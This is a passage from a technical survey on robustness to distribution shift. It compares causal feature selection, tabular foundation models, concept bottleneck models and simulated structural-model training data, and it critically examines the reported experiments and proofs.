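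The line has exceptions. Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2023 that the two accuracies can be negatively related on real data. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) trained models on eight large tables, with up to about ten million rows, and tested them mostly on later time periods. With smaller training sets, performance under the original and new conditions mostly rose together, but from around a million rows the two could diverge. When neural networks were tuned on data from the training period, extra rows kept improving performance in that period but worsened it in the new one on three tasks: weather, flight delays and cooking times. The decline was smaller for boosted trees. When the tuning data resembled the new conditions, performance there generally held steady or improved with more rows.

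This bears on Nastl and Hardt's result because they also tuned in the training domain. Judging by the sizes of their validation sets, their income and unemployment tasks had roughly 1.0 and 1.3 million training rows, about the size at which the trouble started. Models given all features still outperformed models given only causal features on both tasks, but Nastl and Hardt's advice to build the best possible model on all features may be less safe with ten million rows. Rubachev and colleagues did not test causal features. Their results suggest fixing the problem with tuning data from the new conditions, which requires no causal knowledge.

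The strongest new models are tabular foundation models. Such a model trains in advance on many real or synthetic tables, then receives labelled rows from a new table as context and predicts the remaining rows without further training (Shaheen, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*). *LimiX* (2025) reports that a model of this type ranked first both in and out of domain on ten TableShift datasets. The paper suggests that the causal data used in training may be the reason, but gives no experimental evidence for this. If so, causality helped by shaping the training data, without anyone giving the model a list of approved inputs.

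Foundation models are also vulnerable to distribution shift, even with large samples. In one test, Rubachev and colleagues gave TabPFN 3.5, a recent foundation model, flights from the pandemic months of 2020 and asked it to predict delays in 2024. Adding some flights from 2023 to its context helped. But even with these, its predictions eventually got worse as they added more flights from 2020. The predictions of a neural network that used the 2023 flights only for tuning were steadier.

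### Hidden confounders and their proxies

Reddy and colleagues argue that inputs that don't cause the outcome can help in a new domain because the distribution of hidden confounders differs between domains. In the earlier example of an unrecorded gene, half of obese people carry the gene in the training population, but only a tenth do in the new one. A model that uses only obesity therefore predicts a diabetes rate of 30% among obese people in the new population, where the true rate is 22%.

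Suppose the survey also records whether a parent had diabetes. In this toy population a parent's illness has no effect of its own, but 80% of gene carriers have a diabetic parent, compared with 20% of non-carriers. Among obese people in the training population, the diabetes rate is then 36% for those with a diabetic parent and 24% for the rest. In the new population only 26% of obese people have a diabetic parent, so the model's average forecast falls to 27%, which is about five points too high instead of eight. A genetic test would remove the remaining error. Family history helps because it is a proxy for the gene, but a model limited to causes would have excluded it.

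Reddy and colleagues try to prove something more general. Their measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $\phi(X)$ the features that the model extracts from its inputs, and $E$ the domain. Their central theorem concerns a hidden confounder that influences both inputs and outcome, where the inputs are either all causes of the outcome or all effects of it. It states that

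$$I(Y; \hat{Y}) = I(\phi(X); Y \mid E) - I(\phi(X); Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

In words, the prediction is as informative as the features within each domain, minus whatever information the model fails to use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each domain, and that looking only for relations common to all domains wastes information.

The proof doesn't support a claim this broad. For inputs that cause the outcome, it relies on two inequalities:

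$$I(\phi(X); E \mid Y) \ge I(\phi(X); E) \quad \text{and} \quad I(Y; E) \ge I(Y; E \mid \phi(X)).$$

But by the definition of mutual information, the left side minus the right side always has the same size in both inequalities, with opposite signs. If one inequality is strict, the other is false, so both hold only when both are equalities. This happens only when features carry as much information about the outcome in the pooled data as they do within domains. A shifting confounder will often break this equality. In Reddy and colleagues' own illustration, the outcome rises with the input inside every domain but falls with it in the pooled data.

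The same paper has a more modest result that is safer to rely on. Adding a variable increases the information available within domains if it provides any information about the outcome that the existing inputs and the domain don't. Reddy and colleagues also argue that adding a proxy for the confounder, such as family history above, makes the relation between inputs and outcome more stable. Consistent with this, prediction error fell as they added proxies in simulations with known confounders.

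Their evidence that hidden confounders affect the real datasets is weaker. They estimated the size of each kind of shift in eight TableShift tasks and found all of them significantly above zero, including mechanism shift. But for seven of the tasks, the estimate of mechanism shift is between 1.9 and 2.1 bits, which can't be right because the outcomes are all yes-or-no and a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit. They also asked GPT-4o to list possible confounders for several datasets, which produced plausible candidates but no measurements.

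The rejections by invariant causal prediction are better evidence that relations differ between domains, though they don't show that a confounder is responsible. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the equation for the outcome differs between states. This would make a causal predictor less accurate in a new state even if the survey recorded every relevant fact about a household.

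Nastl and Hardt favour simpler explanations. They point out that social scientists have never expected causal effects to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. Nastl and Hardt also note that using all features is correct when the new domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions and each kind has the same risk as before. The best possible classifier in one domain is then also the best in the other. Flexible models with plenty of data get close to that classifier, and leaving out inputs only moves them away from it.

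### Whether the test was fair to causes

The theorem assumes that the model has *all* the direct causes. In the two tasks with intensive-care data, Nastl and Hardt's strict list had five inputs out of 7,491. For predicting death in hospital, these were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. Those alone are unlikely to predict survival well, so the result provides little evidence about how a complete list would perform.

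This objection is weaker for the arguably causal sets, which are much larger (1,445 inputs in the hospital tasks) and still gave no clear advantage over the full set. But they include variables that the outcome may influence, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them either. Anyone who tries to use the theorem on data like these has to choose between a list that is probably incomplete and one that probably contains some effects of the outcome. The experiments therefore fairly test the method as people would use it, even where they don't test the theorem well.

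Nastl and Hardt write that "our findings don't contradict the theory". They claim that typical tabular data are unlikely to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and that advocates of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks on which those methods succeed.

A second complaint is that the shifts were too mild, since in theory the causal predictor does better only when symptoms shift a lot. Some of the shifts were substantial: in the poverty task, which moves from US citizens to non-citizens, the accuracy of a constant answer changes by 21.6 points. The kind of shift also matters more than its size. Nastl and Hardt simulated data from a known graph and shifted one part of it at a time, by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all inputs gave the best accuracy when they shifted the outcome, the causes, the confounders or the merely correlated inputs. Using only the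 causes gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong and affected nothing but the symptoms.

Treating everyone's blood pressure would change one symptom and leave the rest alone. Moving a model from one population to another rarely produces such an isolated shift, because people in another state differ in the causes, their hidden circumstances and their outcomes all at once. None of the study's 16 tasks resembles the blood pressure example, so they are good evidence about transfer between populations but hardly any evidence about policy interventions.

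Nastl and Hardt themselves describe a case of the second kind. In the 1990s Gregory Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying and could be treated at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk in such data because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care, which saved them. A policy of sending low-risk patients home would have denied them that care.

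The flexible model fails badly here, but restricting it to a list of approved causes might not have prevented the failure. Asthma affects survival in those hospitals, partly through the treatment it triggers, so it could well have been approved as a cause. The builder needs to represent the treatment decision itself and know that the new policy changes it, which is closer to building a structural model than to shortening the list of inputs.

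### The nearest things to a win

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, set out to show that predictions based on causes generalise better. They used the records of about 187,000 hospital patients to predict six outcomes over the next 24 hours, including sepsis, kidney injury and death. They trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on older ones. For each outcome, an algorithm selected between 17 and 27 of the 39 inputs as causes.

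The causal model matched or beat invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and other robustness methods in most cases, even though those methods used every input. When Cheng and colleagues continued training their model with all 39 inputs, it did even better on the older patients. A split by admission date, before and after 2014, led to similar conclusions. Using fewer inputs reduced the number of measurements a hospital would need, but it did not make the model more robust than the same design with all 39.

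"Causal" also means something weaker here than in Nastl and Hardt's study. The algorithm keeps an input if it helps to predict a later outcome, on the assumption that outcomes never influence the inputs. It counted creatinine as a cause of kidney injury. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and doctors use it to diagnose the injury, so a doctor sorting the inputs by hand would probably have called it a symptom.

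*CAFE* (2026) relaxes the restriction to causal variables, using an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new inputs without forbidding any. On US census data it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance across states and years, while a rival method that ignores causes did worse than the raw inputs alone in two of three shifts. Outside tabular data, Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods on two image benchmarks, one of which uses photos of wild animals taken in different places.

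They also cite a study of hospital records in which human knowledge clearly did help. Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its information system, so the same measurements appeared under different names and codes, and models trained on the raw records became much less accurate. Models trained on clinical concepts, in which experts had grouped different records of the same bodily quantity, stayed surprisingly accurate. The experts needed to know which columns measured the same quantity, but they did not need to know which quantities cause death.

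## Concept bottlenecks in images and medicine

The hospital models that kept their accuracy when the record system changed used clinical concepts that experts had assembled from raw columns. In an image, a single pixel doesn't represent a concept such as a bone spur or a black wing, so nobody can restrict a model to chosen concepts by removing inputs. A concept bottleneck model instead learns to detect concepts that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those detections alone.

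### From pixels to concepts to a grade

*Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, studies two cases. In the first, the input is a knee X-ray and the outcome is a four-level grade of osteoarthritis. Between them are ten concepts that radiologists use to decide the grade, such as bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, the input is a photograph of a bird, the outcome is one of 200 species, and 112 yes-or-no concepts describe features such as wing colour and beak shape.

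A network $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept scores $g(x)$, and a smaller network $f$ uses only those scores to make a prediction $f(g(x))$. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts $c$ and the outcome $y$. The loss term $L_Y$ measures the error in the predicted outcome, and $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$.

There are three ways to combine them. In independent training, $f$ learns from the concept values that people recorded, $g$ learns to detect the concepts, and the builder connects the two only afterwards. In sequential training, the builder trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the scores $g$ produces, so $f$ can adjust to the detector's usual mistakes. Joint training fits both networks at once by minimising

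$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big).$$

With $\lambda$ at zero, this is an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches sequential training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) warns that results depend heavily on $\lambda$. Koh and colleagues set it to 1 for the knee data and 0.01 for the bird data.

Their 2020 results put a price on the constraint under familiar conditions:

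| Model | Error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it slightly. This is not very surprising, because radiologists assign the grade by looking at these signs, so the concepts contain most of what determines it. On the bird task, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the stricter versions' error rates were about 6.5 points higher.

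The knee model also needed less data. A sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues explain this with a simple linear case that has $d$ inputs, $k$ concepts, and noise variances $\sigma_C^2$ in the concepts and $\sigma_Y^2$ in the outcome. With plenty of data, the extra error that comes from having a finite sample is at most

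$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

times as large as it is in a model without concepts. For ten concepts, 1,000 inputs and an outcome ten times as noisy as the concepts, this limit is 0.1. Clean concept labels teach the network what to look for, and it then has only ten weights to learn from the noisy outcome. The calculation assumes that the concepts really do determine the outcome, apart from noise.

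### Correcting a concept

A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can overwrite it and let $f$ recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections with a user who always knows the true value. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck had the lowest error once the user had corrected all ten, because its $f$ was trained on true concept values.

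The bird results also improved, but Koh and colleagues call them optimistic, both because real users make mistakes and because of how the labels were made. The original labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. A correction therefore gives the model the typical value for the right species, even if the individual bird looks different.

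One knee model that Koh and colleagues trained jointly with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when the user corrected its concept scores. Those scores no longer corresponded closely to the concepts they were named after.

### When the bottleneck leaks

Suppose a model has to tell crows from grackles using only the concept "black wing". Both birds have black wings, so the concept can't separate them. But the model scores the concept from 0 to 1, and it can learn to give crows 0.95 and grackles 0.85. Both scores count as "yes", so a check of the concept finds no errors. The outcome network can then name every bird correctly with a cut-off of 0.9.

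Joint training encourages this. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, scoring grackles at 0.85 instead of 0.95 raises the average concept loss by about 0.06, while separating the species lowers the outcome loss by up to 0.69. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the increase in concept loss adds only 0.0006 to the total loss.

The information must come from something in the picture. If the grackles in the training photos usually stood near water, the network may have learned to lower the "black wing" score whenever it detected water. It then gives a crow at the beach a score of 0.85 and classifies it as a grackle. Corrections also go wrong, because when a user confirms that a grackle's wing is black, the software moves the score towards the top of its usual range and the model changes its answer to "crow".

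Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the loss, which requires each score to contain the information needed to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still meet this requirement.

To measure leakage, they left some known properties of the images off the concept list, then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed beyond what the true concepts already revealed. In one set of artificial images, the task was to name an object's shape, and its horizontal position was one of the properties left out. The internal representation of an ordinary network with no bottleneck removed 35% of the uncertainty about horizontal position, and a standard bottleneck removed 28%. A popular variant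 that represents each concept as a vector removed 43%, more than the ordinary network. Scores also carried information about vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.

On the same images, the standard bottleneck identified an object's shape correctly 99.9% of the time, even though the listed concepts contain very little information about shape. Two variants that put a stricter limit on what reaches the outcome network were correct only 24% of the time, so most of the standard bottleneck's accuracy came from information that the design was supposed to block.

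Their remedy adds a third loss term that penalises scores for differing from a fixed target, which depends only on the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are 3 and −3. Crows and grackles would both have to score 3 on "black wing", which would remove the difference between their scores. A weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At its strongest setting, the scores in the artificial images contained no measurable information about the omitted properties, and accuracy on shape fell to 25%.

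On real photographs, Almudévar and colleagues also withheld part of the concept list. The strongest penalty then lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 70.5% on everyday objects, from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds and from 91.1% to 88.7% on mammals and other animals. These drops are a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost when a bottleneck actually restricts the model and the concept list is incomplete. Even so, the penalty reduced measured leakage on everyday objects only from 18.5% to 17.6%. It did make corrections more reliable. Standard bottlenecks sometimes made more errors after users corrected many concepts, while models with a mild or medium penalty improved the most. On the animal photos, where there was very little leakage to begin with, all the methods responded to corrections about equally well.

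Newer bottlenecks often don't use hand-labelled concepts. Instead, a language model lists phrases, and a pretrained image-text model scores how well each phrase fits the image. In these bottlenecks, leakage shows up as correct answers supported by irrelevant concepts. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) found that a bottleneck that simply adds up weighted scores used "streetlights and road signs" as evidence that a satellite picture showed a sea or lake. On a standard set of everyday images, it used "horse's foot" and "feline" as evidence of a frog. Setting 13 such concepts to zero reduced its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%.

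They blame part of this on the linear sum, which uses correlated concepts to compensate for its poor fit. Their alternative learns a curve for each concept from boosted decision trees. They tested both models with decoy concepts, made by adding noise to altered copies of real scores. On satellite scenes, with about five concepts per class, half of the concepts the linear model selected were decoys, while the non-linear model selected no decoys. Information about the outcome from outside the listed concepts can still leak through the non-linear model.

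### Names are not causes

Even a bottleneck that didn't leak would not be a causal model. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, like the cough in the earlier lung cancer example. With the bird concepts, causation runs from the label to the concept, since a crow has black wings because it is a crow. Most concepts in this literature are anti-causal, in the sense used for the diabetes survey.

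So the worst-case theorem for causal predictors gives no reason to expect these models to be robust. They could still be robust if the relation between concept and outcome stays the same in the new domain. Crows, for example, have black wings in front of any background, so a model that uses only the relation between wing color and species should still work when the background changes. But the model also has to detect the concept in the new images, which may be harder.

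### Swapped backgrounds and confounded scans

Koh and colleagues tested this by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds across species. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the three bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%.

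The bottlenecks did better because many species share a concept such as black wings. During training, scenery predicted species perfectly, but it predicted black wings poorly because they appeared in front of many kinds of scenery. The rate of concept errors was still about twice as high as on the original photographs, and the models got almost half of the birds wrong. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

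Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, ran a larger version of the test on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They built ten datasets in which a second property matched the diagnosis perfectly in the training data. In one, the positive training cases came from one sex and the negative cases from the other, and the test data reversed this. Others used age, race, skin colour, body position or hospital. A model that relies entirely on the second property scores 100% in training conditions and 0% in the test.

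Their own model, KnoBo, gets its concepts from medical documents. GPT-4 turned passages from the PubMed research database into 150 questions, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung). Another language model then processed the written reports for a separate collection of 377,110 X-rays and marked which questions had a yes answer in each report. The researchers used these labels to train a detector for each question. KnoBo then takes a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs, with a penalty on weights whose signs differ from those a language model labeled medically sensible.

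The table shows average accuracy over five datasets of each type. All the models used image networks trained beforehand on the same medical images.

| Method | X-rays, in-domain | X-rays, reversed | Skin, in-domain | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained network, fully retrained | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
| Same kind of network, frozen, with a linear layer | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
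| Network trained on the concepts, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 59.1% |
| Bottleneck plus a bypass around it | 95.2% | 30.6% | 92.2% | 52.0% |
| Bottleneck with concepts selected on the confounded data | 93.5% | 34.8% | 89.9% | 51.4% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 70.5% |

KnoBo lost several points in-domain but gained far more when the confounding reversed. Causal constraints were supposed to offer this trade-off, but Nastl and Hardt almost never found it in tabular data. KnoBo would outperform the frozen network on X-rays if more than about one patient in six didn't fit the confounded pattern in the training data, and on skin lesions if more than about one in four didn't.

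The classes were balanced, so random guessing would score 50%. KnoBo averaged only 58.8% on X-rays, and it scored 38.8% on the dataset confounded by age and 45.3% on the one confounded by body position. It had become less dependent on the misleading property but still relied on it. The skin results are more convincing, with accuracy above 58% in all five datasets.

A complete reversal is also an extreme shift, since a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere will rarely find that every association in the training data has flipped. Yang and colleagues also trained and tested all the methods on ten ordinary, randomly split datasets. On X-rays, KnoBo was 0.7 points less accurate than the frozen network. On skin lesions, it was 4.7 points less accurate than the frozen network and 6.2 points less accurate than the fully retrained one. They attribute the larger gap on skin lesions to the lack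 of a big collection of skin images with written reports, which led them to use captions from another AI model.

### Removing a misleading concept by hand

A bottleneck also lets users delete a concept they recognise as a shortcut. Bénard and colleagues tried this on MetaShift, a collection of photographs that show objects alongside different other objects. In one task, most beds in the training photos had a cat on them, and the test photos had dogs. A user who notices that the model relies on cats to identify beds can set the "cat" concept's contribution to zero without retraining the model.

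Over six such shifts, the non-linear bottleneck's average accuracy fell from 0.848 to 0.831 after this pruning. The linear one started at 0.850 and ended 0.050 below the non-linear one. Deleting the concept raised accuracy on the new photos in only one of the twelve combinations of model and shift, by 0.4 points. In the task with cats, the linear model went from recognising 78% of beds to recognising none, while the non-linear model went from 87% to 82%, evidently because it had learned other signs of a bed.

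Retraining the model after deleting concepts works better. Bénard and colleagues used composite pictures that, during training, show land birds on land and water birds on water. They sorted the concepts their models had chosen into those about the bird ("hooked seabird beak") and those about the scene ("harbor"), then refitted each model with only the bird concepts.

| Model | Familiar pairings, before | After | Unfamiliar pairings, before | After |
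|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94.0% | 88.5% | 41.7% | 54.9% |
| Non-linear | 94.5% | 90.8% | 46.5% | 54.7% |

Retraining based on a person's judgement about which concepts would stay reliable lowered accuracy by about 4 to 6 points in familiar conditions and raised it by about 8 to 13 points in unfamiliar ones. Without the retraining, the linear model called every bird on water a water bird and every bird on land a land bird, so it got every familiar pairing right and every unfamiliar one wrong. Even after retraining, both models got most water birds on land wrong. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary network for comparison.

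### Noise and altered concepts

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how easily small changes to a picture alter a model's answer. They used an image generator that starts from a list of random numbers and uses a set of concepts midway through. They could add noise to the random numbers, which varies the whole picture slightly, or switch chosen concepts on or off before the generator drew the picture. They then counted how often a standard classifier and a concept bottleneck built on the same type of network changed their predictions.

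On bird pictures, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the standard model at every level of noise and of concept switching. With the least noise, it changed its answer for 31.4% of pictures, compared with 27.1% for the standard model. With five of the 15 concepts switched, the rates were 80.1% and 77.7%, the only difference that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On a simpler task with ten very different classes, noise almost never changed either model's answer.

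These numbers measure stability, not accuracy. A bird with five altered features may look like a different species, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right. Generated birds have no true species, so Zhang and colleagues used the two models' shared answer on the original picture as the reference.

They describe the bottleneck's concept scores as comparatively stable. The scores moved an average distance of 1.87 when one concept was switched and 4.46 when ten were, about 2.4 times as far. But this is straight-line distance, which would grow only about 3.2 times even if each of ten concepts moved independently and as far as the first. The standard model has no concept scores, so this measure has no baseline either.

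Earlier studies disagreed about whether bottlenecks resist deliberate attacks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the studies attacked different things. In their test, the bottleneck held up better than the standard model when the attack altered the generator's random numbers, but worse when it altered the concepts. The choice of concepts also mattered, though not in a simple way. On the ten-class task with the most concepts switched, the bottleneck was slightly more stable than the standard model with a list of 27 concepts and slightly less stable with a list of 36. All the bottlenecks in the study were built on frozen networks, and bottlenecks trained from start to finish may behave differently.

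Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) report in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bottleneck is more robust to corrupted images when it arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so that "dog" falls inside "animal" and deleting "animal" also deletes "dog". They mainly compare this bottleneck with ones that treat concepts as a flat list, so their results are stronger evidence about how to build a bottleneck than about whether to use one.

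### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that concept corrections help many modern bottlenecks much less on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Yet corrections should be especially valuable when an unfamiliar image, such as a blurred X-ray, may confuse a network but a radiologist can still make out the bone spur.

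The cause is a deliberate form of leakage. Concept lists are usually incomplete, so designers add a bypass that carries extra information from the image to the outcome network. The bypass can be a direct side channel or a vector for each concept that holds more than a yes or no. It recovers the accuracy that an incomplete list would lose on familiar images. But when images are unfamiliar, it carries values unlike any in the outcome network's training data, and these remain after a person has corrected the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Adding mild random noise to bird photographs made a model with vector concepts significantly less accurate than on clean photographs, even after users had corrected every concept.

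A plain bottleneck doesn't have this problem. A correction replaces a concept's score with a fixed value, so once a user has corrected every score, the prediction no longer depends on the image. Accuracy is then the same for clean and noisy images. This is an advantage for a doctor working with the model, but the robustness comes from the doctor, who has to recognise every concept in the noisy image.

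Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for any image: after people have filled in some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those concepts alone. Their own model, MixCEM, tries to meet it by turning the bypass down when an image looks unfamiliar. It represents concept $i$ by

$$\bar{c}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x),$$

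where $\bar{c}_i$ is a fixed vector for the concept, $r_i(x)$ is the extra information from the image, and $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the model's uncertainty about the concept in bits. If the model gives the concept a probability of 95%, about 71% of the extra information gets through. At 50%, none does. They report that MixCEM beat strong alternatives on both familiar and shifted images, with and without corrections.

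The method depends on the model being unsure when an image is unfamiliar. The paper's measurements on noisy bird photographs support this assumption. It seems less likely to hold when the model has learned a shortcut, because a network that predicts "black wing" partly from the scenery could be confident and wrong.

### Restriction or knowledge

A concept bottleneck gives the network additional labels to learn from and restricts the outcome network to using only the predicted concepts. The 2020 results allow a rough separation of these two effects. An ordinary network that also learned to predict the concepts, but did not have to predict through them, got 16.2% of birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for the plain network and 19.9% for the joint bottleneck. This suggests that the labels improved accuracy while the restriction reduced it. On knees, the labels alone accounted for more than two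 thirds of the bottleneck's small improvement over the plain network. However, these figures are for images similar to the training data, and Koh and colleagues did not report how the network with concept labels but no bottleneck performed on birds with swapped backgrounds.

Yang and colleagues' baselines allow the same comparison under a shift. On X-rays with reversed confounding, a linear layer on a frozen network reached 30.7% accuracy. Training the network on the concept labels first, without a bottleneck, raised this to 55.1%, and KnoBo reached 58.8%, so the knowledge accounts for most of the gain. On skin lesions the corresponding figures were 52.1%, 59.1% and 70.5%, and most of the gain came with the bottleneck. This split is approximate because KnoBo also used a language model's advice about the signs of the weights, which adds knowledge rather than restriction. On the ordinary X-ray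 datasets, KnoBo was also about six points more accurate than the network that had learned the concepts without a bottleneck.

Restricting the model to its concepts is still necessary. The model with a bypass had the same list of concepts as KnoBo, but it used the misleading property through the bypass and did no better under reversal than the frozen network. Weaker concept detectors may explain part of its failure, since it scored concepts by matching images to text. When Yang and colleagues gave KnoBo detectors of that kind, its overall score fell by about four points on X-rays and five on skin lesions. Another bottleneck, which used the confounded data to select its concepts, also did little better than the frozen network on X-rays and slightly worse on skin lesions.

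The pretrained networks in these comparisons were strong for their time, and they were usually the benchmark on familiar images. Uyterlinde and colleagues treat a linear layer on the unrestricted features as the upper bound for their bottlenecks. Every model in Yang and colleagues' table was pretrained on relevant images, but this did not remove the shortcuts. None of these studies tests the large multimodal models of 2026, which may already have learned many of the concepts.

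Textbooks contributed less than the title of Yang and colleagues' paper suggests. On the confounded X-rays, KnoBo averaged 72.9% across the training and reversed conditions when GPT-4 listed concepts without consulting any documents, 72.0% when it used textbooks, and 74.3% when it used PubMed. On skin lesions, the list made without documents did as well as the one from PubMed. Two medical students rated nearly all the lists as highly relevant to diagnosis, but were less sure that an image could show whether each concept was present. Teaching the network to recognise the concepts made more difference than finding better ones, and for X-rays this teaching depended on reports radiologists had already written.

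## Structural models as guides and teachers for flexible models

On the confounded X-rays, most of KnoBo's gain came from training a network on the radiologists' concepts, and the bottleneck itself added less. Knowledge can therefore help a flexible model without restricting it. Structural models can provide a lot of knowledge, because once someone has written down the equations, a computer can simulate any amount of data, including data on policies no government has tried.

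### Hard and soft uses of the same theory

Liang describes fitting a model as searching a set of permitted prediction rules for the one that best fits the data. A hard constraint shrinks the set, and if it removes the true rule, the search can't find that rule no matter how much data there is. Softer methods leave the set unchanged but influence which rule the search finds.

One soft method adds a penalty for disagreeing with the theory:

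$$L_{\text{total}}(f) = L_{\text{data}}(f) + \lambda\, L_{\text{theory}}(f).$$

Suppose the data suggest a price of \$10, the theory implies \$8, and both losses are squared distances. With $\lambda = 1$ the model predicts \$9, and with $\lambda = 4$ it predicts \$8.40. When $\lambda$ is zero the theory has no influence, and when it is very large the theory is effectively a hard constraint. As with the partial weights on the symptom in the blood sugar example, a middle value can work better than either extreme. But the best value depends on how wrong the theory is, which the builder usually doesn't know.

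A builder can also use the theory to construct extra inputs for a flexible model, or train the model to correct the theory's errors. Another option is to pretrain a network on data simulated from the theory, then train it on real data in small steps and stop early. The network's outputs stay closer to the theory's when real data are sparse, because plentiful real data can override what it learned in pretraining.

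### A simulated economy under a new policy

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tested several of these methods on DSGE-Gym, a set of eight simulated economies. The most basic economy has 11 variables, such as output, wages and investment, and two kinds of shock. A model receives this quarter's variables and next quarter's shocks, and predicts next quarter's variables. It trains on 5,000 simulated quarters in which government spending is normally about 20% of output.

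Xu then tested the models under a policy that raises normal spending to about 25% and makes departures from it last longer. In a separate test, Xu kept the old policy but made the shocks five times their usual size. On new data from familiar conditions, the models' errors ranged from about 0.004 to 0.08, where an error of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of a variable in the training data.

To see how much simulated experience helps, Xu trained the same models on a wider set of 5,000 quarters. Of these, 3,000 had shocks between one and five times the usual size, and 2,000 came from four other spending policies.

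| Model | New policy, ordinary training | New policy, wider training | Large shocks, ordinary training | Large shocks, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.690 | 0.021 | 0.254 | 0.407 |
| Plain neural network | 1.177 | 0.064 | 0.379 | 0.393 |
| LSTM | 2.778 | 0.109 | 3.436 | 1.404 |
| Transformer | 2.913 | 0.297 | 3.824 | 1.498 |

(An LSTM is a network with a memory, and a transformer is the design behind language models. Both were small here and read the last eight quarters.)

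Training on the wider data reduced the transformer's error under the new policy by about 90%, but linear regression had the lowest error in three of the four columns. Choosing a less flexible model would have avoided most of the added error from large shocks without using any economic theory. Under the new policy, however, even linear regression needed the wider data to predict well.

The benefit also depended on how the new policy changed the state of the economy. In three other economies, the government made unemployment benefits more generous, introduced a carbon tax, or made it cheaper to start a firm, and each change moved the economy away from its familiar states. The transformer's errors were 4.2 to 15.1 with ordinary training and 0.15 to 0.31 with wider training.

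In another economy, the central bank doubled its response to inflation, which kept the economy closer to its usual state. The transformer's error was only 0.194 before wider training, which lowered it to 0.140. On a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank, a similar policy change gave an error of 0.156, and wider training raised it to 0.251. Xu suggests the error rose because a network of fixed size had too much to learn. The small errors before wider training fit Rudebusch's finding that moderate changes in monetary policy barely disturb fitted relations.

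Xu reports that wider training also made the LSTM and transformer less accurate under the original policy. The results tables cover only the unfamiliar conditions, so they don't show how much accuracy the models lost.

### Approximate theory, imposed directly

Xu also forecast directly from the theory, using a linear approximation that is accurate near the economy's normal state. On large shocks, its error was about 0.80, compared with about 0.37 for the plain network. Linearity can't fully explain this error, since linear regression on simulated data had an error of only 0.254.

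It also did not help to penalize the plain network for breaking same-period rules, such as output equaling consumption plus investment plus government spending. The network already obeyed those rules in familiar conditions. Xu left out of the penalty the rules that link today's decisions to expectations about the future, which matter most when conditions change.

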